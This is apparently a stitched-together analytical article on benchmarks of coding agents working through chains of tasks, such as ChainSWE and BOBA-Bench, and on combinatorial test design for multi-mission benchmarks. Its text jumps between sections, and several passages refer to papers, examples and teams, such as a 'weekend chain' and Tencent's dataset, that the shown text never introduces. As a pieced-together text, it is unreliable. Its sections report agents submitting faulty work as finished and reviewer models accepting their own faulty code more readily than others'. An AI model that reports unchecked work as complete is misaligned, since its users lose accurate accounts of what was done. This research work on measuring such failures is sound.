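When a coding agent finishes a mission, the next one starts from the files it changed. Clearing the conversation removes the agent's old messages but leaves its mistakes in the code. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a new conversation helped models that had submitted faulty work as finished. Each model tried the next request on the same faulty code, both in the old conversation and in a new one. The new conversation made no clear difference for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, and Claude Fable 5 failed 4 percentage points more often in the new one.

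*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such mistake spread. An agent had to add a function that let a library for reading lists of code changes accept a list as plain text. The function dropped the line endings when it split the text, and it failed hidden tests. The agent's next mission was to let another part of the library accept text. It found its earlier function, reused the same line splitting and failed again. When it started from the developers' version of the first change instead, it completed the second mission.

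The agent had no record of its earlier conversation, so this isn't self-conditioning. It simply reused the code it found.

### The same bugs on correct and faulty code

For *ChainSWE*, Jin and colleagues gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. For each later bug, the models started from code with either the developers' correct fixes for the earlier bugs or their own fixes, and either began a new conversation or continued the old one. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed at each position in the 97 chains of three bugs.

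| Model | Earlier fixes | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | correct | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| | own, new conversation | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| | own, same conversation | 61.9 | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | correct | 60.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| | own, new conversation | 60.0 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| | own, same conversation | 60.5 | 39.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | correct | 44.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
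| | own, new conversation | 44.7 | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| | own, same conversation | 45.4 | 26.1 | 14.1 |

The first bug is the same test in all three conditions, and the scores on it are close. When the earlier fixes are correct, the later bugs are easier than the first, so harder bugs can't explain why GPT-5.5's accuracy falls from 62.5% to 28.2% when it builds on its own code.

However, the share of chains with every bug fixed fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, averaged over all the models. A model that has fixed everything so far has no earlier failures to build on, so most of the damage occurs in chains that already contain a failure. GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug in 28% of chains and every bug in about 23%, so most of its successes on the third bug came in chains with no earlier failure. After an earlier failure, it fixed the third bug at most about one time in ten.

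Jin and colleagues also examined 663 failures on second and third bugs. Of these, 318 (48%) disappeared when the model started from correct earlier fixes. Some of the 318 may have disappeared by chance, since the paper doesn't report repeated runs. If a model fixes a bug half the time, it will fail when building on its own fixes and pass when starting from correct ones a quarter of the time, even when the starting code makes no difference.

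### Which tests count

The size of the loss depends heavily on whether a mission has to pass only its own tests. Pan and colleagues compared building on the developers' code with building on the agent's own, using 100 chains of three missions. They tested five coding systems with two models each and scored the results in two ways.

The first score counts a mission as correct if the code passes that mission's tests. On this score, an agent's accuracy on second and third missions fell 5.6 points when it built on its own code. The second score also requires the code to pass the tests from all earlier missions, and on this score accuracy fell 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%.

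The gap on later missions is unlikely to be due to chance. On first missions, where both conditions started from the same code, the agents that would go on to build on their own work scored only 1.8 points higher. On the stricter score, agents passed 346 later missions only when they started from the developers' code and 66 only when they started from their own.

Most of the loss came from failures the agent inherited. In 68% of missions, the agent's starting code already failed tests from earlier missions. Only 1.9% of these missions ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when agents did the same missions on the developers' code. Agents also scored 7.6 points lower on the new work alone.

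The loss disappeared when the starting code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues left out missions that the earlier changes had already solved and found that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, a difference small enough to be noise.

Inherited test failures probably explain much of the steep fall in ChainSWE too. Each bug comes with a list of tests that have to keep passing. These lists come from the developers' history, in which the earlier bugs are already fixed, so they can include tests for those bugs. An agent that fails to fix the first bug might then fail the second as well, even if it fixes the second one correctly.

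GPT-5.5's scores fit this explanation. If failing to fix one bug made every later bug in the chain count as failed, and the model otherwise did as well as it does on correct code, it would fix 44% of second bugs (0.625 × 0.704) and 33% of third bugs (0.625 × 0.704 × 0.759). The observed figures are 40.5% and 28.2%. On this reading, the ChainSWE scores by position resemble chain success rates.

ChainSWE's results are also inconsistent. In the main results, accuracy over all bugs falls by 22 points, from 58.9% when models build on correct fixes to 36.5% when they build on their own. But an appendix splits the scores into six groups by the source of the bugs, and accuracy falls by between 2.0 and 10.8 points in each. The average fall across the groups can't be outside that range, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or scoring rules. The appendix may count only the tests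 for the new bug, which would give a fall closer to the 5.6 points that Pan and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

### Fixes that do too little or too much

An earlier fix can harm a later one in two ways. In under-editing, the agent leaves out part of the change that the developers made. In over-editing, it also changes code that the developers left alone. Among the later failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, under-editing was the cause about nine times as often as over-editing.

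DeepSeek-V4-Pro under-edited in an extreme case, a project whose three bugs all involved the same file. For the second bug, it wrote a script that reproduced the problem but never changed the file. It then failed to fix the third bug, which it had solved when the second had been fixed correctly. GPT-5.5 over-edited in DSPy, a library for writing programs that use language models. Its fix for the second bug changed an extra file, which the third bug also involved. Four tests that had previously passed then failed.

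The prompt's instruction to make "the minimal changes" that would meet the issue's requirements may have encouraged under-editing. The developers' fixes also sometimes included wider restructuring that the bug report didn't mention. In MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers changed five files, while the agent changed only the two that the report named, and a later test relied on the developers' other changes. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't always infer such requirements from the earlier reports, and that this accounts for a small portion of the failures.

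Pan and colleagues found that in 26% of the cases where an agent inherited failures, the tests used names or function inputs that the agent's code didn't have. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new work in this second group, so missing names or inputs can't be the whole explanation.

### Memory, summaries and sub-agents

Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average. The seven models fixed 36.9% of bugs with the earlier conversation and 36.5% without it. GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8% when it kept the conversation, while the other six models changed by no more than about two points.

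Jin and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation can't undo damage already in the code. Memory could still help an agent detect that something needs repair, but the agent would have to identify the mistake in its own record, which usually ends with the agent treating the work as finished.

Two other ways of managing context did worse than keeping the full text. In the first, a model summarised older messages once the conversation passed 50,000 tokens. In the second, sub-agents read and edited the files so that less code entered the main agent's context. When missions built on the agent's own fixes instead of correct ones, accuracy fell by a relative 33% with the full text, 40% with summaries and 41% with sub-agents.

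This is a limited test of summaries because many runs would never have triggered one. With a new conversation for each bug, the full text peaked at only about 48,000 tokens on average. The sub-agents also caused problems unrelated to chains. Even when the earlier fixes were correct, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 61.8% of bugs on its own and 36.2% with sub-agents.

### Twenty requests in a row

*BOBA-Bench*, by Cuadron and Gupta, tests newer models on much longer chains. Its ten models include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Each of its 280 chains consists of 20 consecutive changes from the history of a Python project. A model turned the developers' tests for each change into a written request. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, works on the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether its work passed. Each model attempted every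 chain eight times.

The paper gives four success rates that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Single requests on the developers' correct code, average | 95% |
| Requests completed inside chains, range across models | 66–84% |
| Chains in which everything works at the end, average | 51% |
| Chains with no miss or breakage at any point, average | 39% |

The 95% may be somewhat too high for the benchmark as a whole. Cuadron and Gupta measured it only at points in a chain that each model could also reach with its own correct code, after retries. Depending on the model, 9 to 22 of the 140 projects had no such points, and the requests in those projects may well be harder.

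The second figure looks low because a request counts as incomplete while any earlier request's test still fails. Across all ten models, 27% of requests were incomplete. The agent introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests. In another 18%, it introduced no new failure but left an old one unfixed. An agent can therefore do most of its new work correctly and still have a low completion rate.

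The 39% is close to what multiplication alone predicts if each model has the same chance of a first failure at every request. The predicted share of perfect chains is only 0.6 to 2.9 points above each model's observed share. More chains work at the end than stay perfect throughout because agents sometimes repair an earlier failure. Of 1,697 first attempts that broke at some point, only 360 (21%) worked again by the final request.

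### What an unresolved failure costs the next request

The next table shows the percentage of requests that each of five of the models completed from different starting points. For the second column, the model kept retrying the earlier requests until its code passed the hidden tests. The last four columns come from ordinary chains, grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing.

| Model | Developers' code | Own checked code | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
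|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 78.3 | 69.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.6 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |

The first two columns show that models work nearly as well on their own code, once it has passed the tests, as on the developers' code. The difference averaged 1 point across the eleven models compared. It was clearly above zero for only three, including the two older Opus models in the table, at 3 to 4 points. Pan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different projects and models.

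Code that passes its tests can still cause failures in later missions. In one case, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the mission exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that mission and the next. Then the project gained code that relied on the shared definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests in the third mission.

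The fall across the last four columns overstates the effect of earlier failures, because difficult chains collect more failures and also contain harder requests. For a fairer test, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same requests on two versions of the code, one containing the model's unnoticed failure and the other written by the developers. They counted only failures of the new request's own tests, in percent:

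| Model | On code with an unnoticed failure | On the developers' code | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5 | 13.5 | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

An unnoticed failure lowers accuracy on the next request by somewhere between 9 and 19 points, though the result for Claude Fable 5 is also compatible with no effect. A cruder comparison, which matched requests by position but not by difficulty, gave differences of 18 points for Fable 5 and 24 for GPT-6 Astra. About 9 points of each difference therefore came from harder requests or from the way the comparison selected requests.

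### Do later requests fail more often?

Cuadron and Gupta describe the failure rate in BOBA-Bench as roughly constant. The rate they mean is the chance that a chain with no failures so far has its first one at the next request. These are the figures by position, in percent:

| Model | Requests 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 3.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
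| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Later requests fail somewhat more often even when no earlier request in the chain has failed. Most of the rise comes after the first five requests. The increase within a typical chain may be larger than these averages suggest, because difficult chains drop out of the count first. Failures may become more common because a longer chain contains more working features that the agent can break. The requests also differ from one position to the next, and later ones may be harder because the project has grown.

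This rate excludes chains that have already failed, while the ChainSWE scores by position include them. BOBA-Bench scores also fall steeply when they include inherited failures. At the twentieth request, models pass the new request's own tests in 84 to 94% of the chains that get that far. But 29 to 55% of these chains contain a failing test from an earlier request, and everything works in only 39 to 67%.

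The two benchmarks also differ in how early the first failure occurs. In ChainSWE, models fail to fix the first bug 44% of the time on average. In BOBA-Bench, the share of chains with a failure doesn't reach that level until between the tenth and fifteenth requests. A three-request version of BOBA-Bench would show almost no decline, because only about 7% of chains would contain a failure after two requests. If accuracy on the third request were 15 points lower in those chains, the average across all chains would fall by only about one point.

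A third difference is how closely the missions depend on one another. ChainSWE accepts only bugs whose fixes overlap in files, functions or classes, while BOBA-Bench uses whatever the developers did next. Because BOBA-Bench's projects are small, 89% of requests change a file that the previous request also changed, but only 29% use a function, class or module that the previous request introduced. An agent can therefore often fail one request and still have the code it needs for the next.

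Closer links between missions plausibly make accuracy fall more steeply, but the evidence is mixed. In BOBA-Bench, a failure still lowered accuracy by 14 to 26 points when the next request didn't touch the failed code, though the intervals are wide. *FeatureArc*, in which every stage extends the same feature, suggests that closer links do matter. In one of its 73 tasks, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that calls it and waits for the job to finish. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. This 48-point gap is far larger than any in BOBA-Bench, but difficult features probably account for part of it, since *FeatureArc* doesn't also test the same stage starting from correct code.

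### Why agents don't notice

Agents in BOBA-Bench tested their work before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote instead of what they were asked to do, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and its tests.

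In at least 43 of 300 silent misses that the researchers examined, the agent had a warning, because its own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden check.

Tests of the new feature alone also miss damage elsewhere. In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure was in something that had worked before, usually the agent's own work and most often from about three requests earlier. GPT-5.6 caused such a failure in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. One request was to add three decorators, which are markers that programmers place above a function. Two of these, used alone, registered the function as a command. The next request was to make all three work together. In its new conversation, the agent checked whether it had to preserve any older behaviour and saw that the decorators had arrived in the latest change, which was its own. It decided there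 was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote them. The decorators then worked together but no longer worked alone, and they stayed broken for the rest of the chain.

Remembering the previous request might have prevented this mistake, but memory doesn't seem to solve the wider problem. Agents in *FeatureArc* keep one conversation throughout a task, but they never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of stages that followed a failed one. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but 28.5% of features worked at the end. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features.

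*FeatureArc* finds that agents broke working code in only 3.3% of features whose new behaviour works. But its final check for damage uses tests that passed before the first stage, so it covers the original project and not what the agent added along the way. The result seems to conflict with BOBA-Bench, but agents seldom broke the original project there either. Of 731 first failures that broke something, 624 affected an earlier request and only 103 affected the original code alone.

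Faulty tests may explain some of the failures in BOBA-Bench. Cuadron and Gupta used models to examine all 4,787 new failures in the first attempts. The models attributed 795 of them, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, since two models gave the same label in only 55% of cases in an earlier check. Another model or attempt had passed 96% of the requests from a correct starting point, so most of them were at least possible.

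### Can a second model catch the mistakes?

A developer might ask another model to review each change before the next request. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by giving each of the ten models 1,090 faulty implementations and a correct version of each. The models reviewed one implementation at a time. They could write and run tests, and had to accept the implementation, reject it or abstain.

Reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GLM-5.3 accepted 94% of the faulty implementations, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of them but also rejected 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 77% of the faulty implementations and rejecting 8% of the correct ones, but it accepted the correct version and rejected the faulty one in only 19% of pairs. The three GPT models also accepted more of their own faulty code (68 to 82%) than of other models'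 (37 to 52%).

These cases were hard to review because each faulty implementation came from an agent that considered it finished, usually after testing it, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone. The result applies to silent misses and doesn't mean that models can't recognise faulty code in general.

### One message that the work failed

Agents can repair some of these failures when told that their work is wrong. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the work. The share of chains that worked at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the ten models and was clearly above zero for seven of them.

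With the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that worked rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, and each chain took 47 to 294 more model calls.

Repairing a mistake seems to remove its harm to later requests. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra repaired 45% of its misses after one message. After a successful repair, it failed the next request 5.1% of the time, compared with 28.2% after an unsuccessful one. The 5.1% rate was close to the 4.3% rate after requests it had passed on the first try. The other four models in this test showed the same pattern. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repair, because the mistakes that agents can fix may be simpler and followed by easier requests.

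Repeating the message gave smaller and smaller gains. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one message and 54 to 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. One message that named the failing tests worked about as well as three that only rejected the work.

Checking can help even if the checker sometimes rejects correct work. When the researchers rejected one in ten correct submissions, chain success fell by at most 2 points. Agents asked to repair work that was already correct left it working about 98% of the time. Rejecting half of the correct submissions cancelled most of the benefit of checking, but agents still did no worse than without it.

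## Why mission combinations grow exponentially

Yu and colleagues said they stopped at four missions because accuracy was falling and because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The growth is exponential because each added mission multiplies the number of sequences by four. But a benchmark needs that many dialogues only if it has to contain every sequence. Software testers face the same problem with combinations of settings, and they have ways to cover the combinations most likely to matter with far fewer tests.

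### Four choices at every mission

Write S for a mission that needs a single tool, M for one that needs several, R for a plain reply, and Q for a clarifying question followed by a tool call. A chain can start with any of the four types, and any of the four can come next, which gives 16 sequences of two missions:

| First mission | then S | then M | then R | then Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | SS | SM | SR | SQ |
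| M | MS | MM | MR | MQ |
| R | RS | RM | RR | RQ |
| Q | QS | QM | QR | QQ |

Each of these can continue in four ways, so there are 64 sequences of three missions and 256 of four. In general,

number of sequences of N missions = 4ᴺ

The weekend chain is SMQR, one of the 256 sequences of four missions: a weather forecast, then traffic and attractions, then a dinner booking, then a coat. There are 340 sequences of one to four missions (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), 1,024 of five and about 1.1 trillion of twenty. A team that wrote a million dialogues a day would need about 3,000 years to write one for each sequence of twenty.

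In *C³-Bench*, Yu and colleagues swap the base and exponent in two of these powers, writing 2⁴ for two missions and 3⁴ for three. The first swap doesn't change the value, since 2⁴ and 4² are both 16, but 3⁴ is 81, while 4³ is 64. The paper's totals are still correct at 16, 64 and 256, or 336 altogether.

### What 256 dialogues buy

*Multi-Mission Tool Bench* has 256 entries of each length. If the team spread them evenly over the sequences, each sequence gets this many examples:

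| Missions | Sequences | Examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 |

The last row doesn't depend on the assumption, because a set of 256 dialogues that contains all 256 sequences must contain each exactly once. Cutting those dialogues short, as the team seems to have done, produces the other three rows.

One dialogue can't give a reliable estimate of an agent's accuracy on a mission sequence, because the score can only be 0 or 100%. If an agent passes the only SMQR dialogue, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such dialogues runs from 2.5 to 100%. Running that dialogue twenty times would improve the estimate only for that dialogue. The agent might fail because of an awkward restaurant tool rather than the sequence, and only other SMQR dialogues with other tools could show that.

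Yu and colleagues nevertheless draw a heatmap of each model's accuracy with one cell per sequence. They take strong contrast between cells, with many pale ones, as a sign of poor robustness. But an agent with a 50% chance of success on every four-mission sequence would have about half its cells at 0% and half at 100%, which is the strongest contrast possible. The three-mission cells have the same problem to a lesser degree. An agent that is right 40% of the time on every sequence would get all four examples wrong in about 8 of the 64 cells. Some of the contrast is therefore due to chance, and many pale cells may only mean that the model has low accuracy overall.

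The 256 dialogues are much more useful when an analyst pools them. Each mission type comes fourth in 64 dialogues, and each pair of types fills the third and fourth places in 16. Because the design is balanced, a type that comes fourth follows each of the other types equally often. The design is therefore suitable for studying one or two positions at a time, but not whole sequences.

### More than mission types

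Mission type is only one of the ways in which chains differ. Every mission after the first also relates to an earlier one by an omitted detail, a reference or a distant detail. With three relations for each later mission, the count becomes

4 × 12ᴺ⁻¹

which is 6,912 for four missions. This is somewhat too high, because a second mission can't depend on a detail more than two user messages back. Ruling that out leaves 4,608. The 256 four-mission dialogues can contain at most 6% of these, and the team didn't try to enumerate them. According to *C³-Bench*, Yu and colleagues assigned the relations at random.

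The count also depends on how finely a designer divides the types, and the benchmark's 256 dialogues cover every sequence only for the four broad types. Yu and colleagues split missions with several tools into three kinds, depending on whether the agent can make the calls in parallel, has to make them one after another, or needs a mixture. That makes six types and 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences of four missions, at most a fifth of which can appear in 256 dialogues. The tools come from a public collection with 50 categories, such as weather or finance, and writing each of the original 256 sequences once per category would take 12,800 dialogues.

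When agents continue from their own history, the outcomes of earlier missions matter too. Each earlier mission was either right or wrong, so each one doubles the number of possible situations. A fourth mission can follow eight patterns of outcomes, so the 256 sequences become 2,048 situations, or 55,296 with the three relations included. By the twentieth mission, each sequence of types has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible patterns of earlier outcomes.

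A designer can't fill these cells by writing more dialogues, because the agent determines the outcomes. An agent that gets 90% of missions right, independently of one another, will start a fourth mission after three failures in only one of every 1,000 dialogues on average. To study rare patterns, researchers have to insert the errors themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did in their adding task.

### What the coverage score counts

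Yu and colleagues compare benchmarks by the share of possible sequences that each contains. Their own benchmark contains 100%. The next highest share is 39.7%, in the third version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls.

The 39.7% score evidently covers every length up to four missions, since it matches 135 out of 340. The paper describes the score as a share of the "four-mission" space, which suggests a denominator of 256, but no whole number out of 256 rounds to 39.7% (101 gives 39.5% and 102 gives 39.8%). The first two versions of BFCL confirm the denominator of 340, because they have only three types of single mission and their score of 0.9% is 3 out of 340. By the same rule, ToolBench and four other benchmarks should score 0.6%, not the 0.0% reported, because the paper credits each with two types of single mission.

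Three quarters of the score depends on the longest sequences, so a benchmark with every sequence of up to three missions would score only 25%. Extra examples of a sequence don't raise the score, so a benchmark with one dialogue for every sequence gets the same 100% as one with fifty per sequence. The score measures variety, which does differ between these benchmarks, but it doesn't indicate how precisely a benchmark measures accuracy.

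### When a random sample is enough

Many users of a benchmark want a single figure, such as an agent's average accuracy over chains of a certain length. For that, a designer can draw sequences at random. If the agent's true success rate is p and the designer draws n chains independently, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula for the standard error does not include the number of possible sequences. With 256 chains and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points, whether the chains come from the 1,024 possible sequences of five missions or the 1.1 trillion of twenty. Similarly, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

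Random draws are an inefficient way to cover every sequence. A set of 256 random four-mission dialogues would contain about 162 of the 256 possible sequences, and collecting them all would take about 1,570 draws on average. The missing sequences don't bias an average, though, because each sequence had the same chance of being drawn.

A random sample of real use also reflects how often people ask for each type of mission, which an even spread over all sequences doesn't. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, GPT-4o's accuracy is 55% on missions that need a single tool, about 41% on those that need several, 75% on those that need a plain reply and 36% on those that need a clarifying question. With equal weights, its average is 51%. If half of users' missions needed a single tool, 30% needed a plain reply and 10% were of each other type, its average would be 57%.

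A random sample can miss a rare but serious failure, so an average isn't enough where such a failure would be dangerous. If an agent always fails on one of the 1,024 five-mission sequences, its average accuracy falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and 256 random draws have only a 22% chance of including that sequence.

### Covering every pair in 16 chains

Software testers look for this sort of failure, but they can rarely try every combination of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) write in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that testers seldom need to, because most failures depend on one setting or on two together, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up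 to three for 98%. No failure in the systems they reviewed needed more than six.

A tester who relies on this pattern can use a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column is a setting. In an array of strength 2, every pair of values for any two columns appears in at least one row. In a NIST example with four settings of two values each, five tests cover every pair, while testing every combination would take 16.

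For agents, each column can be a position in the chain and each value a mission type. These 16 chains of five missions contain every pair of types at every two positions:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSSSS | SMMRQ | SRRQM | SQQMR |
| MSMMM | MMSQR | MRQRS | MQRSQ |
| RSRRR | RMQSM | RRSMQ | RQMQS |
| QSQQQ | QMRMS | QRMSR | QQSRM |

For example, M comes second in four chains, and the fifth missions in those chains are Q, R, M and S. In the same way, for any two positions, each type in one is paired exactly once with each type in the other. This takes at least 16 chains, because any two positions have 16 possible pairs and each chain supplies one of them.

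Each pair appears equally often, so the table is also an orthogonal array. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists one of this size, with 16 rows and five columns of four values. Longer chains need slightly more rows. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest covering arrays for four values have 19 rows for six columns and 21 for seven.

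Covering every combination of three positions takes more tests, but still far fewer than a full list. Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests cover every triple for ten settings with four values each, while random tests would need more than 900. For chains of ten missions with four options each, that means testing 151 chains out of 1,048,576. If the size of the combinations to cover stays fixed, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly constant number of tests, whereas it squares the number of chains in a full list. *Partial Covering Arrays* (2016) explores using even fewer tests by allowing a small share of the combinations to go untested.

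These methods also work for agents, but a designer needs several examples of each pair because an agent may fail a chain by chance. A conventional program usually fails the same test every time, so one failure reveals a fault. If a team writes 16 different dialogues for each of the 16 chains above, it has 256 dialogues of five missions, with 16 examples of each pair at any two positions. Tencent's 256 dialogues of four missions provide the same number of examples. The growth in combinations therefore didn't prevent Tencent's team from adding a fifth mission, though each dialogue would have taken more work to write.

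The team would give up information about combinations of three or more missions. Using an array of strength 2 means assuming that these combinations have little effect beyond that of the pairs they contain. The evidence for this assumption comes from ordinary software, where Kuhn and colleagues still warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40% of faults or more. Nobody has established a similar pattern for chains of missions.

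Suppose that after three plain replies in a row, an agent tends to answer the next request in plain text even when the request needs a tool. None of the 16 chains would reveal this, because the only one with three plain replies in a row, RSRRR, ends after the third.

The array can also lead researchers to attribute an effect to the wrong cause. In these 16 chains, the third mission needs a single tool exactly when the first two missions are of the same type. If starting with two missions of the same type made an agent worse at the fifth mission, the single-tool mission in third place would appear to be the cause. A designer can reduce this problem by swapping the types differently in each copy of the array, so that the same coincidence doesn't recur.

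Random sampling does nearly as well as the array when the set is large. With 256 random chains, each pair would appear about 16 times at any two positions, and a missing pair would be extremely unlikely. The array matters more for small sets, because 16 random chains would miss a particular pair at two given positions 36% of the time.

A full list avoids the false attributions, but with one dialogue per sequence it isn't much better at finding unusual combinations. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate on most fourth missions but always fails when the second, third and fourth missions form one particular combination of types. It would fail all four dialogues with that combination in Tencent's set. But it would also fail all four dialogues for about 4 of the other 63 combinations by chance, and the results wouldn't be enough to tell the real weakness from the chance failures.

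### Every adjacent pair in 17 missions

Some failures depend on which input came immediately before. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing three. One fault occurred when an operator selected X-rays by mistake, changed the setting to electrons and started the beam within about eight seconds. The machine then delivered a high-energy X-ray beam. Testing each setting separately wouldn't have exposed the fault.

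To cover every such succession, Kuhn and colleagues use de Bruijn sequences. A de Bruijn sequence is a loop of symbols that contains every run of a given length exactly once. For pairs of four mission types, the loop has 4² = 16 missions. A chain has a beginning and an end, so the designer has to repeat the first mission at the end to include the last pair, which makes 17:

S S M S R S Q M M R M Q R R Q Q S

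Reading the chain in overlapping pairs gives SS, SM, MS, SR and so on through all 16 pairs. As separate dialogues, the same pairs would take 32 missions. The shortest chain that contains every run of s missions has 4ˢ + s − 1 missions, which is 66 for runs of three and 259 for runs of four. A single chain of 259 missions would therefore contain every sequence for which Tencent's team wrote a separate dialogue.

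But a single chain of this kind would be a poor test of an agent. The pair SS starts the 17 missions and QS ends them, so an agent that gets worse along the chain would seem to have trouble with QS. A designer can correct for this by using 16 chains, 272 missions in total, that each start at a different point in the loop, so that every pair appears once in each of the 16 positions. If the agent continues from its own history, separate chains also prevent one early mistake from affecting every later result.

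Starting at different points doesn't change what comes before each pair. In this loop, MS always follows another S, so the results for MS would also include any effect of that earlier mission. The design works well only if an agent's performance depends mainly on the current mission and the one before it.

There are reasons to doubt that. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* reports that when failures in ordinary software involved a sequence of events, it generally mattered only that one event had happened before another, whether or not they were adjacent. Agents also lose accuracy when they need a detail from several messages back, and a coding agent can break a feature it added three requests earlier. The 17 missions contain such distant pairs, but their irregular distances make them hard to compare. The 16 chains of five missions test each pair at every distance up to four.

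## How benchmark designers choose between longer chains and more of them

A team with the budget to write 1,024 missions can group them into 256 chains of four or 51 chains of twenty. Longer chains can expose mistakes that take many missions to appear, but shorter chains give a more precise average because there are five times as many of them. The costs of checking the missions and running agents on them also depend on chain length.

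### Writing and checking the missions

The missions in a chain have to fit together, so a team can't write them separately. For *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*, Yu and colleagues had a model draft three candidates for each mission after the first, based on the dialogue so far. This meant the model couldn't draft the fourth mission until the third was final.

Only 62% of the draft data in *C³-Bench* was correct. Annotators raised this to 94% by checking each mission, then each dialogue as a whole, then one another's work. A senior expert then settled the disputed cases. Yu and colleagues report a final accuracy of 100%, but this is hard to take literally because the expert checked only a random tenth of the data the annotators had approved.

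Longer chains are more likely to contain an error that checking missed. If 94% of missions are correct and the errors fall at random, 78% of four-mission chains are error-free, compared with only 29% of twenty-mission chains. A designer who wants longer chains of the same quality has to check each mission more carefully.

Cuadron and Gupta faced this problem on a larger scale when they built BOBA-Bench. They began with 439 candidate chains of 20 requests and had three models compare the wording of every request with its hidden tests. All three accepted 74.6% of the requests on the first reading. If the rejected requests were spread randomly across the chains, throwing out every chain that contained one would have left about one of the 439 chains, since 0.746²⁰ is 0.3%. With chains of four, 31% would have survived. Cuadron and Gupta had models rewrite the rejected requests instead. Even then,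 dropping the last 62 disputed requests also eliminated 560 others, because each removal split a run of requests and they discarded any piece shorter than 20.

Using models in place of annotators has its own drawbacks. Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt 14,921 candidate requests eight times each, about 119,000 attempts in all, to find out which ones an agent could solve from the text alone. Only about a fifth of them ended up in the benchmark. People have not yet reviewed the final wording.

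Tests are also harder to get right in a long chain. The tests for a later request should accept any correct version of the earlier work, not just the developers'. Cuadron and Gupta removed 14 chains whose tests broke this rule, a problem they found only after running agents on them. Their grader also has to track which earlier requirements still apply, because by the end of a chain, the developers' later changes had overridden about a quarter of the earlier tests for new behaviour.

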